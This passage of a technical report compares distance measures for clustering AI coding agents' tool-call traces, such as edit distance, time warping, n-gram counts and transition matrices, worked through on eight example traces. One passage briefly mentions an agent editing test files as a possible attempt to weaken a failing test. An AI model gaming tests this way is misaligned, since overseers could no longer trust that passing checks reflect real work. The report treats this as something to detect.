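- E T to E T E: 1/3
- E T E to T E: 1/3

The distances through E T E add up to 2/3, less than the direct distance of 1, so the triangle inequality fails. k-medoids and agglomerative clustering will still run on a table of such distances, but faster algorithms that use the triangle inequality to skip comparisons may skip a pair that is actually close.

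Li Yujian and Liu Bo proposed a normalisation in 2007 that repairs this. With unit costs, and |t| for the length of t, it is

d*(t, u) = 2d(t, u) / (|t| + |u| + d(t, u))

E T and T E now score 4/6 = 2/3, and each leg of the detour scores 2/6 = 1/3, so the detour equals the direct distance and the rule holds. Traces 1 and 2 score 4/12 = 0.33. Traces 1 and 3 still score 8/18 = 0.44, because the formula reduces to dividing the edit distance by the longer length whenever one trace contains all the symbols of the other in order. Oddly, two traces of equal length can't score above 2/3, even if they have nothing in common.

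Neither normalisation removes the effect of length. Under both, the distance between Trace 1 and a loop of k rounds is 2(k − 1)/(2k + 3), which approaches 1 as k grows. At twenty rounds it is 0.88. Traces 7 and 8 differ at every step, but the Yujian–Bo formula puts them only 0.67 apart, closer than Trace 1 is to a twenty-round version of the same strategy.

### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping treats repetition differently. It became popular for comparing recordings of speech at different speeds, where one speaker may hold a sound for longer than another. It has no insertions or deletions. Instead, a step in one trace can pair with several consecutive steps in the other, and the total cost is the number of pairs that don't match:

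D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

Here c(i, j) is 0 if symbol i of one trace equals symbol j of the other, and 1 otherwise. The alignment must pair the traces' first symbols with each other, and likewise their last symbols, so D(1, 1) = c(1, 1).

Stutters, meaning immediate repeats of the same symbol, add nothing to the distance. The distance between R R R T T T and R T is 0, because the single R pairs with all three reads and the single T with all three tests. A repeated loop still adds some distance. Between Traces 1 and 3, the T of Trace 1 can pair with every step from the first test to the last, and the two edits between those tests are mismatches, so the distance is 2, down from 4. In general, k rounds give a distance of k − 1.

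Traces 1 and 2 are also 2 apart under this method, so the loop and the swap add the same distance. Combining time warping with the merged symbols SR and ET reduces the distance between Traces 1 and 3 to 0, because each round becomes a single ET and the loop in Trace 3 becomes a run of repeated ETs. Trace 2 stays 2 away from Trace 1. This is close to the desired result for an analyst who cares about verification but not effort. The drawback is that Trace 4, in which a read separates the edit from the test, moves to a distance of 4 from Trace 1.

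Ignoring stutters can also discard useful evidence. S R E T X and S R E E E E E T X then have a distance of 0, so a run with five edits in a row looks the same as a run with one. Oderinwale found that such streaks were associated with a higher failure rate for DeepSeek-V3.

Dynamic time warping is not a metric, since different traces can have a distance of 0 and the triangle inequality fails. For example, the distance from E to T is 1 and from T to T T T is 0, but the distance from E to T T T is 3, because the single E has to pair with all three tests.

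### The argument over costs

If every edit has a weight of 1, replacing a search with a read counts as much as replacing a search with a submission. Analysts can replace each 1 in the recurrence with a weight specific to the operation, but those weights are difficult to justify.

Sociologists have argued for decades about how to weight substitutions. They took the method, which they call *optimal matching*, from molecular biology, where a substitution can stand for a mutation. One person's career doesn't mutate into another's, so no real process determines how much replacing a year of unemployment with a year of study should add to the distance between two careers. Andrew Abbott and Angela Tsay reviewed the method in 2000, and Lawrence Wu published critical comments in the same journal issue. The choice of weights has remained the main objection. It applies equally to agents, since no run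 turns into another by replacing an edit with a test.

Defenders reply that the operations are only a way to measure similarity and needn't correspond to real events. On this view, the costs express how alike two states are, and the analyst should judge them by whether the resulting groups are informative and stay much the same when the costs are changed within reason. That seems right, but it requires a robustness check that an analyst can easily skip.

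Another option is to estimate the costs from the data. A common rule sets the cost of substituting a for b at 2 − p(b|a) − p(a|b), where p(b|a) is the share of a's that b immediately follows. States that often follow each other therefore have a lower substitution cost. In the eight example traces, a test immediately follows five of the eight edits, and an edit immediately follows three of the thirteen tests that have a next step. Substituting an edit for a test therefore costs 2 − 0.63 − 0.23 = 1.14, less than substituting a read for an edit (1.42) or a read for a test (1.50). The rule treats editing and testing as similar because agents alternate between them, which is a poor reason if the analyst wants to know whether a trace ended with a test.

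### Costs by type of tool

*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses costs set by hand. Its method, TASTE, generates tasks for testing customer-service agents by writing each task around a sequence of tool names. To choose the sequences, it generates 2,000 different ones of up to 15 calls, clusters them with k-medoids, and keeps the medoids, 50 for an airline and 114 each for a retailer and a telecom company. A language model checks each medoid for plausibility, and if one fails, the nearest plausible member of its cluster replaces it.

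The distance is a Levenshtein distance with four levels of substitution cost:

| Substitution | Cost |
|---|---|
| The same tool | 0 |
| Same type and same group, such as searches for direct and one-stop flights | 0.33 |
| Same type but different groups | 0.66 |
| Different types | 1 |

Insertions and deletions each have a weight of 1. A tool's type is "read" or "write" (general-purpose tools count as reads), and its group is the first word of its name.

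Keren and colleagues adopted these costs because unit costs grouped sequences that differed in important ways. With weighted costs, the neighbours of each medoid shared its purpose, such as booking and then updating a flight, whereas unit costs produced sensible medoids whose neighbours included unrelated requests. In one illustration, distances within clusters ranged from 1.0 to 3.98, while the closest two medoids were 5.31 apart. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the illustration uses only three of the 50 airline clusters, chosen for their visibly distinct purposes, and Keren and colleagues report no count or blind rating of coherent clusters.

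The scheme can also place runs with different outcomes closer together than runs with the same outcome. Booking a flight and cancelling one are both writes but belong to different groups, so replacing one with the other costs 0.66, while adding a second reservation lookup costs 1. A run that looks up a reservation and cancels it is therefore closer to one that looks it up and books another flight than to one that looks it up twice before cancelling.

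The coding traces have a similar problem. If the alphabet distinguishes edits to code (Ec) from edits to test files (Et), it is natural to put both in one "edit" group. Traces 1 and 6 then have a distance of 0.33, which is better than a collision, but a possible attempt to weaken a failing test counts only a third as much as one extra read. Types and groups capture what a tool does in general, but the danger often depends on what the agent used it on. Substitution costs can also be computed from text embeddings of the calls, which can take arguments into account.

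Keren and colleagues also use the average distance between sequences to measure how varied a set of tasks is. They compare their new tasks with those in a corrected version of τ²-Bench, an existing benchmark. The ratios in brackets below are calculated from their figures.

| Domain | Mean length, old to new | Mean weighted distance, old to new |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 2.84 to 11.36 (×4.0) | 3.76 to 8.42 (×2.2) |
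| Retail | 4.82 to 10.66 (×2.2) | 4.89 to 7.07 (×1.4) |
| Telecom | 4.53 to 6.50 (×1.4) | 4.32 to 5.50 (×1.3) |

In every domain, length grew by a larger factor than distance, so part of the increase in distance may come from length alone. Other measures in the paper are better evidence of greater variety. The number of distinct sequences among the 50 airline tasks rose from 30 to 50. The share of distinct patterns among all runs of two to six consecutive tools rose from 0.37 to 0.78, even though longer sequences should, if anything, make patterns repeat more.

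Two sets of sequences can have similar average edit distances even when one is much more varied. Keren and colleagues compared 100 airline sequences from TASTE's generator with 100 of the same lengths that GPT-6 Luna had written directly. The mean edit distances were almost the same, 3.51 for TASTE and 3.34 for GPT-6 Luna, but the shares of distinct patterns were 0.84 and 0.49.

### Costs that depend on context

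Better prices for individual symbols can't solve the problem with loops. Suppose inserting or deleting an edit costs c(E), and inserting or deleting a test costs c(T). Trace 1 turns into Trace 2 if the analyst deletes whichever of the two is cheaper and reinserts it on the other side, so the swap costs at most twice the smaller price. Trace 3 contains two more edits and two more tests than Trace 1, which cost 2c(E) + 2c(T). That is at least double the cost of the swap, whatever the prices. (The argument assumes that the costs obey the triangle inequality, so that no chain of substitutions offers a shortcut.)

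Penalties that depend on the neighbouring steps avoid this limit, because an extra edit step can then add little to the distance right after a test and much more elsewhere. Bose and van der Aalst derive such penalties from the log. They define an activity's context as the activities immediately before and after it. If two activities often appear in the same contexts, the method favours substituting one for the other by giving that substitution a high score.

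Suppose activity a occurs n times between x and y, and activity b occurs m times between them. That context adds n × m to the count for the pair a and b. The method sums these products over all shared contexts, divides by the total for all pairs, and then divides by the value expected by chance given how common a and b are. The score is the logarithm of this ratio, so it is positive for pairs that share contexts more than chance predicts and negative for pairs that share them less. A similar calculation scores the insertion of an activity next to a given neighbour.

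On 1,372 traces from a medical imaging system, the scores look sensible. Two commands for the same beam-shaping wedge have a substitution score of 24. The commands to start and stop stepping through the images score −30, which strongly discourages substituting one for the other. TASTE's rules would probably reduce the penalty for substituting such opposites, since both commands are likely to be of the same type. Insertion scores also depend on context. Inserting the command to start stepping forwards scores 1 just after the user stops stepping backwards, but −1 just after the user starts stepping backwards.

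To motivate the method, Bose and van der Aalst use three traces, two that set up and examine a patient and one that positions the equipment. They give every distance between the traces as 5, but the similar pair is only four edits apart: deleting the first command, replacing two others and adding one at the end. Counting each edit as 1 therefore does separate the third trace, but only by a distance of 5 rather than 4, so the example is weaker than they present it but still makes their point.

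They tested the derived costs on a tutorial log of 1,104 telephone repairs with 12 activities, which they divided into five clusters. For each cluster, they built a process model and measured how much of the cluster's behaviour it captured. On the full log, the average was 0.96 with the derived costs and 0.88 with Levenshtein distance, which was barely better than counting activities (0.87). Counting every run of three activities reached 0.92, and it tied with the derived costs on two of the seven samples of the log. Context helped here, but counting runs of activities gave much of the benefit without any edit distance. A log with 12 activities and a well-defined process is also far easier to cluster than a collection of agent runs.

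The derived scores also have technical drawbacks. Bose and van der Aalst calculate distance by dividing the combined length of two traces by their similarity score, so two identical traces have a nonzero distance, and a pair with a negative score gets a negative distance.

A more basic problem is that the method can treat a coding agent's edits and tests as similar. In the eight example traces, the count of shared contexts is 11 for edits and tests, 9 for reads and tests, and 8 for reads and edits, and edits and tests remain the closest pair after the correction for chance. Eight invented traces are far too few to estimate real scores, but agents that alternate between editing and testing will tend to produce the same result in real logs, because the two actions keep appearing in the same places. The method would then assign a smaller penalty to exchanging an edit for a test, which could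 bring Traces 1 and 2 even closer together.

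## Counts of tools and short runs of tools

In the telephone-repair experiment, Bose and van der Aalst got most of the benefit of context by counting runs of three activities, without any alignment. Counting also takes little computation and turns each trace into a vector, which k-means needs.

An *n-gram* (called a "q-gram" in string matching) is a run of n consecutive symbols. Runs of two are bigrams and runs of three are trigrams. A trace of m steps contains m − n + 1 n-grams, so Trace 1 has five single symbols, four bigrams and three trigrams. An *n-gram profile* is the counts of every n-gram in a trace. With n = 1, the profile counts how often each tool occurs, which is called a bag of activities in process mining and a *bag of tools* in this report.

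Let c_g(t) be the number of times the n-gram g occurs in trace t. Two common ways to compare profiles are the L1 distance, which adds up the differences in counts, and the cosine similarity:

L1(t, u) = Σ |c_g(t) − c_g(u)|

cos(t, u) = Σ c_g(t) c_g(u) / (‖c(t)‖ ‖c(u)‖)

Both sums run over all n-grams, and ‖c(t)‖ is the square root of the sum of t's squared counts. A cosine of 1 means two traces contain the same n-grams in the same proportions, and 0 means they have none in common. Subtracting the cosine from 1 gives a distance.

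### The bag of tools

| Traces | S | R | E | T | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The eight traces produce only four different vectors. Traces 1 and 2 have the same vector, and so do Traces 4 and 5, although in each pair one agent tests after editing and the other before. Traces 7 and 8 also share a vector, although their blocks are in opposite orders. Bose and van der Aalst object that the bag gives every reordering a distance of 0, although many make no sense, such as writing to a file before opening it. They add that the same activity can mean different things at different points in a trace. A coding agent's first test may reproduce a bug and its last may check the fix, but the bag counts both as T.

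Counts ignore order, which is sometimes the right choice. *Trace Clustering in Process Mining* (Song, Günther and van der Aalst) uses a small log of six electronics repairs in which staff check the item and its warranty in parallel. Two of the repairs differ only in which check came first, and activity counts sensibly treat them as the same. Tool calls that an agent issues together in one message are a similar case.

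### The swap and the loop trade places

Bigrams restore some of the order. These are the counts for the first three traces:

| Trace | SR | RE | RT | ET | TE | TX | EX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Traces 1 and 2 share only the bigram SR, and each has four bigrams, which occur once each, so their cosine is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25. For Traces 1 and 3, the products of the counts add up to 1 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the lengths of the two vectors are 2 and 4, so the cosine is 6/8 = 0.75.

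Unit-cost edit distance gave the opposite order. It put the swap, which never tests its edit, at distance 2 from Trace 1, and the loop, which edits and tests three times, at distance 4. With bigrams, the loop is nearer. The traces and symbols are the same in both cases, so the encoding alone changes which run a clustering algorithm would tend to group with Trace 1.

The reason is that a swap of two neighbouring steps breaks three bigrams (RE, ET and TX) and creates three new ones (RT, TE and EX), while another round of a loop mostly adds more of the bigrams that were already there. Under cosine, the loop stays nearer however long it gets. With k rounds, its similarity to Trace 1 is

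(k + 3) / (2√(2k² − 2k + 4))

which falls to 0.42 at twenty rounds and never goes below 0.35.

Other distances don't always place the loop nearer than the swap. The L1 distance is 6 for the swap and 2(k − 1) for a loop of k rounds, so the loop is nearer at three rounds, level at four and further away at five or more. Euclidean distance on the raw counts squares the differences, so even at three rounds the swap is still nearer, at √6 ≈ 2.45 compared with √8 ≈ 2.83 for the loop. Plain k-means on bigram counts uses this distance and therefore has the same problem. Scaling every vector to length 1 first fixes it, because the squared Euclidean distance then equals 2(1 − cos), which is 1.5 for the swap and 0.5 for the loop.

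Here are five pairs under several measures. The edit distance is the unit-cost version, and a higher cosine means more similar.

| Pair | Edit distance | Bag cosine | Bigram L1 | Bigram cosine | Trigram L1 | Trigram cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (swap) | 2 | 1.00 | 6 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.00 |
| 1 and 3 (loop) | 4 | 0.88 | 4 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.52 |
| 1 and 4 (two extra reads) | 2 | 0.87 | 6 | 0.41 | 6 | 0.26 |
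| 4 and 5 (swap across a read) | 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 7 and 8 (blocks exchanged) | 6 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.89 | 4 | 0.50 |

### Weightings and what they do to length

Raw counts depend on a trace's length. The L1 distance between two profiles can't be smaller than the difference in the traces' lengths, because every additional step adds an n-gram. For Traces 1 and 3, the distance of 4 equals that minimum, so it comes entirely from the difference in length.

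Dividing each count by the trace's total number of n-grams gives frequencies, which remove most of this effect. Bigram frequencies put Traces 1 and 2 at an L1 distance of 1.50 and Traces 1 and 3 at 0.75, on a scale that ends at 2. Cosine gives the same value for counts and frequencies because it ignores any scaling of a whole vector. Neither makes length irrelevant, since a long loop still shifts the proportions towards ET and TE. (Dividing each bigram count by the number of transitions out of its first symbol, instead of by the total, gives a transition matrix.)

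A third option is to record only whether each n-gram is present. Barbon Junior and colleagues encoded bigrams and trigrams this way. The L1 distance between Traces 1 and 3 drops to 1, since only TE is new. But a loop of two rounds and a loop of twenty have identical vectors, so this encoding is a poor choice for finding stuck agents.

The last weighting, *tf-idf*, comes from text search. It multiplies the count of each n-gram g by log(N/N_g), where N is the number of traces and N_g is the number of traces that contain g, so n-grams that occur in fewer traces get more weight.

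| Bigram weighting | L1, Traces 1 and 2 | L1, Traces 1 and 3 | Cosine, 1 and 2 | Cosine, 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 6 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Frequency | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Presence | 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| tf-idf | 6.6 | 4.7 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

With natural logarithms, SR has a weight of only 0.29 because six of the eight traces begin with it. EX, submission straight after an edit, occurs only in Trace 2 and has a weight of 2.08. The high weight is useful here because EX indicates an untested edit. However, a command that the parser mislabels can also create a rare bigram, and tf-idf would give it just as much weight.

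Tf-idf works badly on a bag of tools. All eight traces contain a read and a test, so both tools get a weight of log(8/8) = 0, however often an agent uses them. Traces 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 become indistinguishable, and Traces 7 and 8 become vectors of zeros, for which the cosine is undefined. Many packages add a constant to avoid zero weights, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Most coding agents use the same few tools in every run, so the number of times a tool is used is often more informative than whether it is used.

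Using tf-idf weights with L1 distance doesn't remove the effect of trace length. The weights are fixed, so the weighted counts still grow with the trace unless they are compared by cosine distance or the raw counts are divided by their total.

### Why different traces have the same bigrams

Trace 4 is S R E R T R X and Trace 5 is S R T R E R X. Their bigrams are:

- Trace 4: SR, RE, ER, RT, TR, RX
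- Trace 5: SR, RT, TR, RE, ER, RX

Both traces contain the same six bigrams, once each, so they have the same vector under every weighting in the table above, even though one agent edits before testing and the other tests before editing.

The two traces collide because both keep returning to the same step, a read. Trace 4 has the form S R (E R) (T R) X. Each bracketed part follows a read and ends with a read, so swapping the two parts leaves the bigram counts unchanged. If the symbols are drawn as points and the bigrams as arrows between them, a trace is a route that uses every arrow exactly once, and a collision occurs whenever a second such route exists.

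More generally, suppose the same run of n − 1 symbols occurs at three places in a trace. Exchanging the two stretches between them doesn't change the n-gram profile. For bigrams, a single recurring symbol is enough, and reads recur constantly in coding runs. Consider an agent that searches, makes three edits and three tests in some order, and submits, with one file read between each step and the next. The edits and tests can come in 20 possible orders, all with the same bigram counts. A test comes after the last edit in only ten of them, so bigram counts can't be used to tell whether the agent ran a test after its last edit.

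Trigrams separate Traces 4 and 5. The two share RER and RTR, but Trace 4 also has SRE, ERT and TRX where Trace 5 has SRT, TRE and ERX, so the L1 distance is 6. Trigrams work here only because the agents read one file at a time. If they read two files at each point, the traces become S R R E R R T R R X and S R R T R R E R R X, which have identical trigrams. In general, if the agents make m reads in a row at each point, n-grams up to n = m + 1 can't separate the traces. Claude 4 often follows one read with another, which makes long streaks of reads likely, so no fixed n is sure to be large enough.

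Moving a block of steps has almost no effect on n-gram counts. Trace 7 contains the bigrams RR twice, RT once and TT twice. Trace 8 has the same counts except that TR replaces RT, so the bigram distance is 2. If each block were fifty steps long, the edit distance would rise from 6 to 100, but the bigram distance would still be 2. Only the bigram where the blocks meet changes, and the extra steps add the same bigrams to both traces.

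To capture how runs begin and end, an analyst can pad each trace with a dummy symbol, as *Similarity Search* (Augsten, 2023) does when extracting q-grams from names. Adding one dummy at each end raises the distance between Traces 7 and 8 from 2 to 6, because the first and last steps now count too. Padding doesn't separate Traces 4 and 5, because both start with a search and end with a submission.

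### Ukkonen's bound

Counts and edit distances are connected, but in one direction only. In 1991, Ukkonen, in *Approximate String Matching with q-grams and Maximal Matches*, described a q-gram distance that takes linear time to compute and gives a lower bound on the unit-cost edit distance. This distance is the L1 distance between two q-gram profiles. If d(t, u) is the edit distance, the bound is

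L1(t, u) ≤ 2q × d(t, u)

Each step belongs to at most q windows of length q, so substituting one step removes at most q old q-grams and adds at most q new ones. This changes the profile by at most 2q in L1 distance. An insertion breaks at most q − 1 windows that spanned the gap and creates at most q new ones, for a change of at most 2q − 1. A deletion does the reverse and has the same bound. By the triangle inequality, d edits change the profile by at most 2qd.

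For Traces 1 and 2, the bigram distance is 6, so the edit distance is at least 6/4 = 1.5. Edit distances are whole numbers, so it must be at least 2, which is the correct value. The bound is useful for finding near-duplicates. For example, to find all pairs within three edits, an analyst can skip every pair whose bigram distance is above 12 and compute the full alignment table only for the rest. The bound assumes raw counts and that each edit counts as 1, so it doesn't carry over to cosine, tf-idf or substitutions that count as less than 1 without a change to the constant.

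Traces that are close in edit distance can't be very far apart in L1, but traces with similar counts can have entirely different orders. Traces 4 and 5, for example, have a bigram distance of 0 and an edit distance of 2, so no multiple of the bigram distance bounds the edit distance. Longer traces can make the gap as large as one likes. If fifty edit calls in a row replace the single edit in both traces, and fifty test calls replace the single test, the bigram counts still match exactly but the edit distance is much larger.

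### The cost of longer n-grams

Raising n removes some collisions but also leaves traces with far fewer n-grams in common. The table below gives the number of possible n-grams for the five example symbols and for the 36 context-dependent symbols in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*. The last column covers the seven distinct strings among the example traces, which form 21 pairs.

| n | Possible with 5 symbols | Possible with 36 symbols | Example pairs that share no n-gram |
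|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 36 | 0 of 21 |
| 2 | 25 | 1,296 | 5 of 21 |
| 3 | 125 | 46,656 | 15 of 21 |
| 4 | 625 | 1,679,616 | 20 of 21 |

When two traces share no n-gram, their cosine is 0, whatever else they have in common. With trigrams, Trace 1 is as dissimilar to Trace 2, which contains the same five steps in a slightly different order, as to Trace 7, which never edits anything. With 4-grams, only Trace 1, its twin Trace 6, and Trace 3 still resemble each other, so there would be almost no similarities to cluster the traces by.

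Real runs are longer and share more, but they also use more distinct tools. With 36 tools there are 46,656 possible trigrams, and a run of 65 steps contains only 63. Bose and van der Aalst make the same point with 100 activities, which allow a million trigrams. They still consider the computation heavy and n difficult to choose, even though logs contain far fewer trigrams in practice. Storing only the nonzero counts solves the memory problem, but it doesn't make runs share more trigrams.

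Labelling errors also matter more as n grows, because one wrong symbol makes up to n n-grams wrong. Badertdinov and Golubev's parser is 82.4% accurate, so if its errors were independent, about 68% of bigrams and 56% of trigrams would be entirely correct.

A reasonable compromise is to combine single tools, bigrams and trigrams in one vector, so that two traces with no trigram in common can still count as similar. The analyst then has to choose a weight for each length. Whether the longer n-grams improve the clustering of agent runs has to be measured, but they are more likely to help when there are few distinct tools.

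### Leaving gaps

A gapped n-gram skips over some of the steps between its symbols. The gapped pair "E, any one step, T" occurs in Trace 4 but not in Trace 5, which contains "T, any one step, E", so gapped pairs can separate these traces without trigrams. With five symbols, pairs with zero to four steps between their symbols cover a window of six steps in 5 × 25 = 125 columns, while 6-grams would need 15,625.

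An analyst can store gapped pairs in two ways, each with a drawback. If at most one step may come between the two symbols, adjacent and gapped pairs can share a column, so that "E then T" means a test one or two steps after an edit. Alternatively, each gap length can have its own column.

| Cosine with Trace 1 | Shared columns | Separate columns |
|---|---|---|
| Trace 2 (swap) | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Trace 3 (loop) | 0.65 | 0.65 |
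| Trace 4 (tests its edit, with reads between) | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Trace 5 (tests before its edit, with reads between) | 0.42 | 0.31 |

Shared columns correctly place Trace 4 closer to Trace 1 than Trace 5 is, because a read between the edit and the test no longer matters. But they also blur the order of neighbouring steps, so the swap is again closer to Trace 1 than the loop is. Separate columns keep the swap far from Trace 1, but they treat ET in Trace 1 and "E, any one step, T" in Trace 4 as unrelated features, so Traces 4 and 5 are equally similar to Trace 1.

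Removing the limit on the gap doesn't solve the problem either. The last edit is untested in S R E T T E X but tested in S R T E E T X. In both traces, counting every ordered pair at any distance gives two cases of an edit before a test and two of a test before an edit. All their other pairs match too, so these counts can't distinguish the traces. If the analyst wants to know whether a test comes after the last edit, a yes/no feature for that will be more reliable than any of these counts.

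### Repeats of any length

Process-mining researchers have also built features from repeats, whose length depends on the log rather than on a fixed n. A *maximal repeat* is a run of symbols that occurs at least twice and cannot be extended on either side without breaking the match. A *tandem repeat* consists of identical copies of a run, back to back.

Trace 3, S R E T E T E T X, has two maximal repeats, ET (three times) and ETET (twice, with an overlap). TE also occurs twice, but always after an edit, as part of the longer repeat ETET. Bigrams count TE as a separate feature, and it accounts for half of the L1 distance between Traces 1 and 3. The three consecutive copies of ET form a tandem repeat. Counting this repeat once, regardless of the number of copies, makes Trace 3 match Trace 1, while counting each copy keeps the agent's effort in the encoding. Merging frequent pairs into new symbols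 finds similar patterns, but the result depends on the order of the merges.

Repeats across the whole collection are more informative than those inside one trace. S R E occurs in Traces 1, 3, 4 and 6, and S R T occurs in Traces 2 and 5. Both are maximal repeats, and they divide the six traces by whether the agent edits or tests first, even when reads come in between. The split is clean partly because all six traces begin the same way. In a real log, a single unexpected step can break a long repeat. The number of features also depends on which traces are in the collection, so adding new traces can change the vectors of the old ones.

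### Profiles with more than tool names

Song and colleagues treat counts as one kind of *trace profile*, a group of numbers that describes one aspect of a trace. The activity profile is the bag of tools, and the transition profile is the bigram counts. Other profiles count the steps each performer carried out, record data attached to the case or its events, or measure performance, including the number of events, the total duration and the typical time between events. An analyst can combine any of these profiles into one vector.

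This is convenient for agent logs, which often record tokens, times and errors alongside the calls. But if one column holds seconds and another counts tests, the seconds will dominate a Euclidean distance unless the analyst rescales both. Length also affects the distance directly, through the performance profile.

In their example of six repairs, Song and colleagues built a process model from the whole log. Its fitness was 0.9, where 1 means the model can reproduce all the recorded behaviour. After they divided the cases into three groups by the tasks performed, the model for each group had a fitness of 1. Six cases chosen to illustrate a method are weak evidence, but the paper also includes a real log of 619 gynaecological cancer patients at a hospital in Amsterdam, with 52 diagnostic activities and 3,574 events.

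For the hospital log, they used only activity counts. They tried several distances and algorithms and preferred Euclidean distance with a self-organising map, a neural network that places similar cases near each other on a grid. This combination produced eleven clusters, of which the paper shows two. One had 352 patients, only 11 activities and a fairly simple process model. The hospital's experts recognised these as patients whom another hospital had already diagnosed and who visited the department once or twice before moving on. The other had 113 patients, and its model was as complex as the one for the whole log. The experts eventually identified these as patients without a diagnosis, who needed more tests.

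Both groups are meaningful, but sequence length could explain much of the split. Patients had 5.8 events on average, and Euclidean distance on raw counts readily separates people who come once or twice from people who come many times. Sorting the patients by number of events might have produced similar groups, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

Bose and van der Aalst compared activity counts with trigrams more directly on the telephone-repair log, repeating their test on the full log and on six random subsets. Average fitness was higher with trigrams every time, at 0.90 to 0.93 against 0.83 to 0.88 for activity counts. The trigram clusters also produced simpler models. On the smallest subset, 40% of the log, the five models had a total of 19 splits and joins with trigrams, 39 with activity counts and 32 with Levenshtein distance. The derived edit costs gave a slightly lower total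 of 16.

Recording order therefore seems to work consistently better than counts alone on this log. The test may somewhat overstate the advantage of trigrams, because the mining algorithm builds its models largely from which activity directly follows which, and n-grams record the same kind of information.

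## Transition matrices and graphs

A *transition matrix* turns bigram counts, which grow with the trace, into shares: for each symbol, it gives the share of times that each other symbol comes next. If c_ab(t) is the number of times b directly follows a in trace t, and n_a(t) is the number of times anything follows a, then

P(b|a) = c_ab(t) / n_a(t)

Each row of the matrix adds up to 1. For Traces 1 and 3, only the row after a test differs:

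| After | Trace 1 | Trace 3 |
|---|---|---|
| S | R: 1 | R: 1 |
| R | E: 1 | E: 1 |
| E | T: 1 | T: 1 |
| T | X: 1 | E: 2/3, X: 1/3 |

In a loop of k rounds, an edit follows (k − 1)/k of the tests. The L1 distance between the loop and Trace 1 is 2(k − 1)/k, which is always below 2, while Trace 2, the swap, is 6 away from Trace 1. The loop is therefore nearer to Trace 1 than the swap is, however many rounds it has. With raw bigram counts, the loop was further away than the swap once it had five or more rounds. The loop is also nearer under plain k-means, without any rescaling.

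The drawback is that the matrix changes little as a long loop gets longer. Ten rounds give a share of 0.90 and a hundred rounds give 0.99, so the two matrices are only 0.18 apart, while the bigram counts are 180 apart. The matrices for one and two rounds are 1.0 apart. An analyst looking for stuck agents should keep a raw count alongside the matrix.

### Rows with few visits

Trace 1 visits T once, so the T row of its transition matrix can only contain a 1 and zeros. If an agent has a fixed probability p of editing again after each test, the share estimated from n tests has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 2/3, that is 0.27 with three tests and still 0.07 with fifty. Sampling error alone can easily make two runs of the same agent look different.

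A larger alphabet leaves fewer transitions for each row of the matrix. A run of 65 steps has 64 transitions, an average of about 13 per row with five symbols but fewer than two with 36.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small amount α to every count before dividing. With α = 1 and five symbols, the distance between the rows after a test in Traces 1 and 3 falls from 1.33 to 0.42. But the rows after an edit, which were identical, are now 0.33 apart, because the added counts change a row based on one transition more than a row based on three. Smoothing towards equal shares therefore reintroduces some of the effect of trace length. Smoothing towards the average row of the whole collection seems better, since a row with few observations then stays close to that average instead of looking uniform. It also supplies a row for symbols that a trace never uses, such as E in Trace 7.

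Matrices also need start and end symbols. Without an end symbol, all the transitions in Trace 7's T row lead to another test, which implies that an agent never stops testing once it starts. With an end symbol, 2/3 of the transitions in that row lead to another test and 1/3 lead to the end. Adding both symbols raises the L1 distance between Traces 7 and 8 from 1.33 to 3.33.

### Which traces collide

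Two traces with the same bigram counts have the same transition matrix, so Traces 4 and 5 still share a matrix, as do Traces 1 and 6.

Dividing by row totals creates more collisions among runs that stop in the middle of a loop. In both S R E T E T and S R E T E T E T, every transition from E goes to T and every transition from T goes to E, so their matrices are identical. A run that repeated the loop a hundred times before its budget ran out would also have the same matrix.

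Adding an end symbol removes these collisions. The number of visits to each symbol must equal the number of arrivals at it, which gives a set of equations with one solution, and multiplying the visits by the shares recovers every count. A matrix with start and end symbols therefore contains the same information as bigram counts with the same symbols. However, the distances between two sequences still differ a lot between the two representations, and clustering algorithms use those distances.

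### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares two lists of shares, p and q, by way of their average. With H for entropy in bits,

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − H(p)/2 − H(q)/2

This measure is 0 when the lists match and 1 when they have nothing in common. A transition matrix has a separate list in each row, so the simplest way to get a single list is to use *transition frequencies*, each transition's share of all transitions in the trace.

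Traces 1 and 2 each have four transitions with a share of 1/4, so each has an entropy of 2 bits. The only transition they share is S to R. Averaging the two distributions gives that transition 1/4 and the six others 1/8 each, for an entropy of 2.75 bits. The divergence is this entropy minus the mean entropy of the two traces, or 2.75 − 2 = 0.75 bits.

For Trace 3, the shares are 1/8 each for S to R, R to E and T to X, 3/8 for E to T and 1/4 for T to E, so the entropy is 2.16 bits. The average with Trace 1 has an entropy of 2.26 bits, so the divergence is 2.26 − 1 − 1.08 = 0.18. Further rounds of the loop raise the divergence towards a limit of 0.66, so here too the loop never gets as far from Trace 1 as the swap does.

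| Pair | Matrix, L1 | Transition frequencies, JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (swap) | 6.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 (loop) | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| 1 and 4 (two extra reads) | 5.33 | 0.60 |
| 4 and 5 (swap across a read) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 and 8 (blocks exchanged) | 1.33 | 0.20 |

The table leaves out start and end symbols. Although Trace 4 does test its edit, it is almost as far from Trace 1 as Trace 2 is, because both measures use only neighbouring steps.

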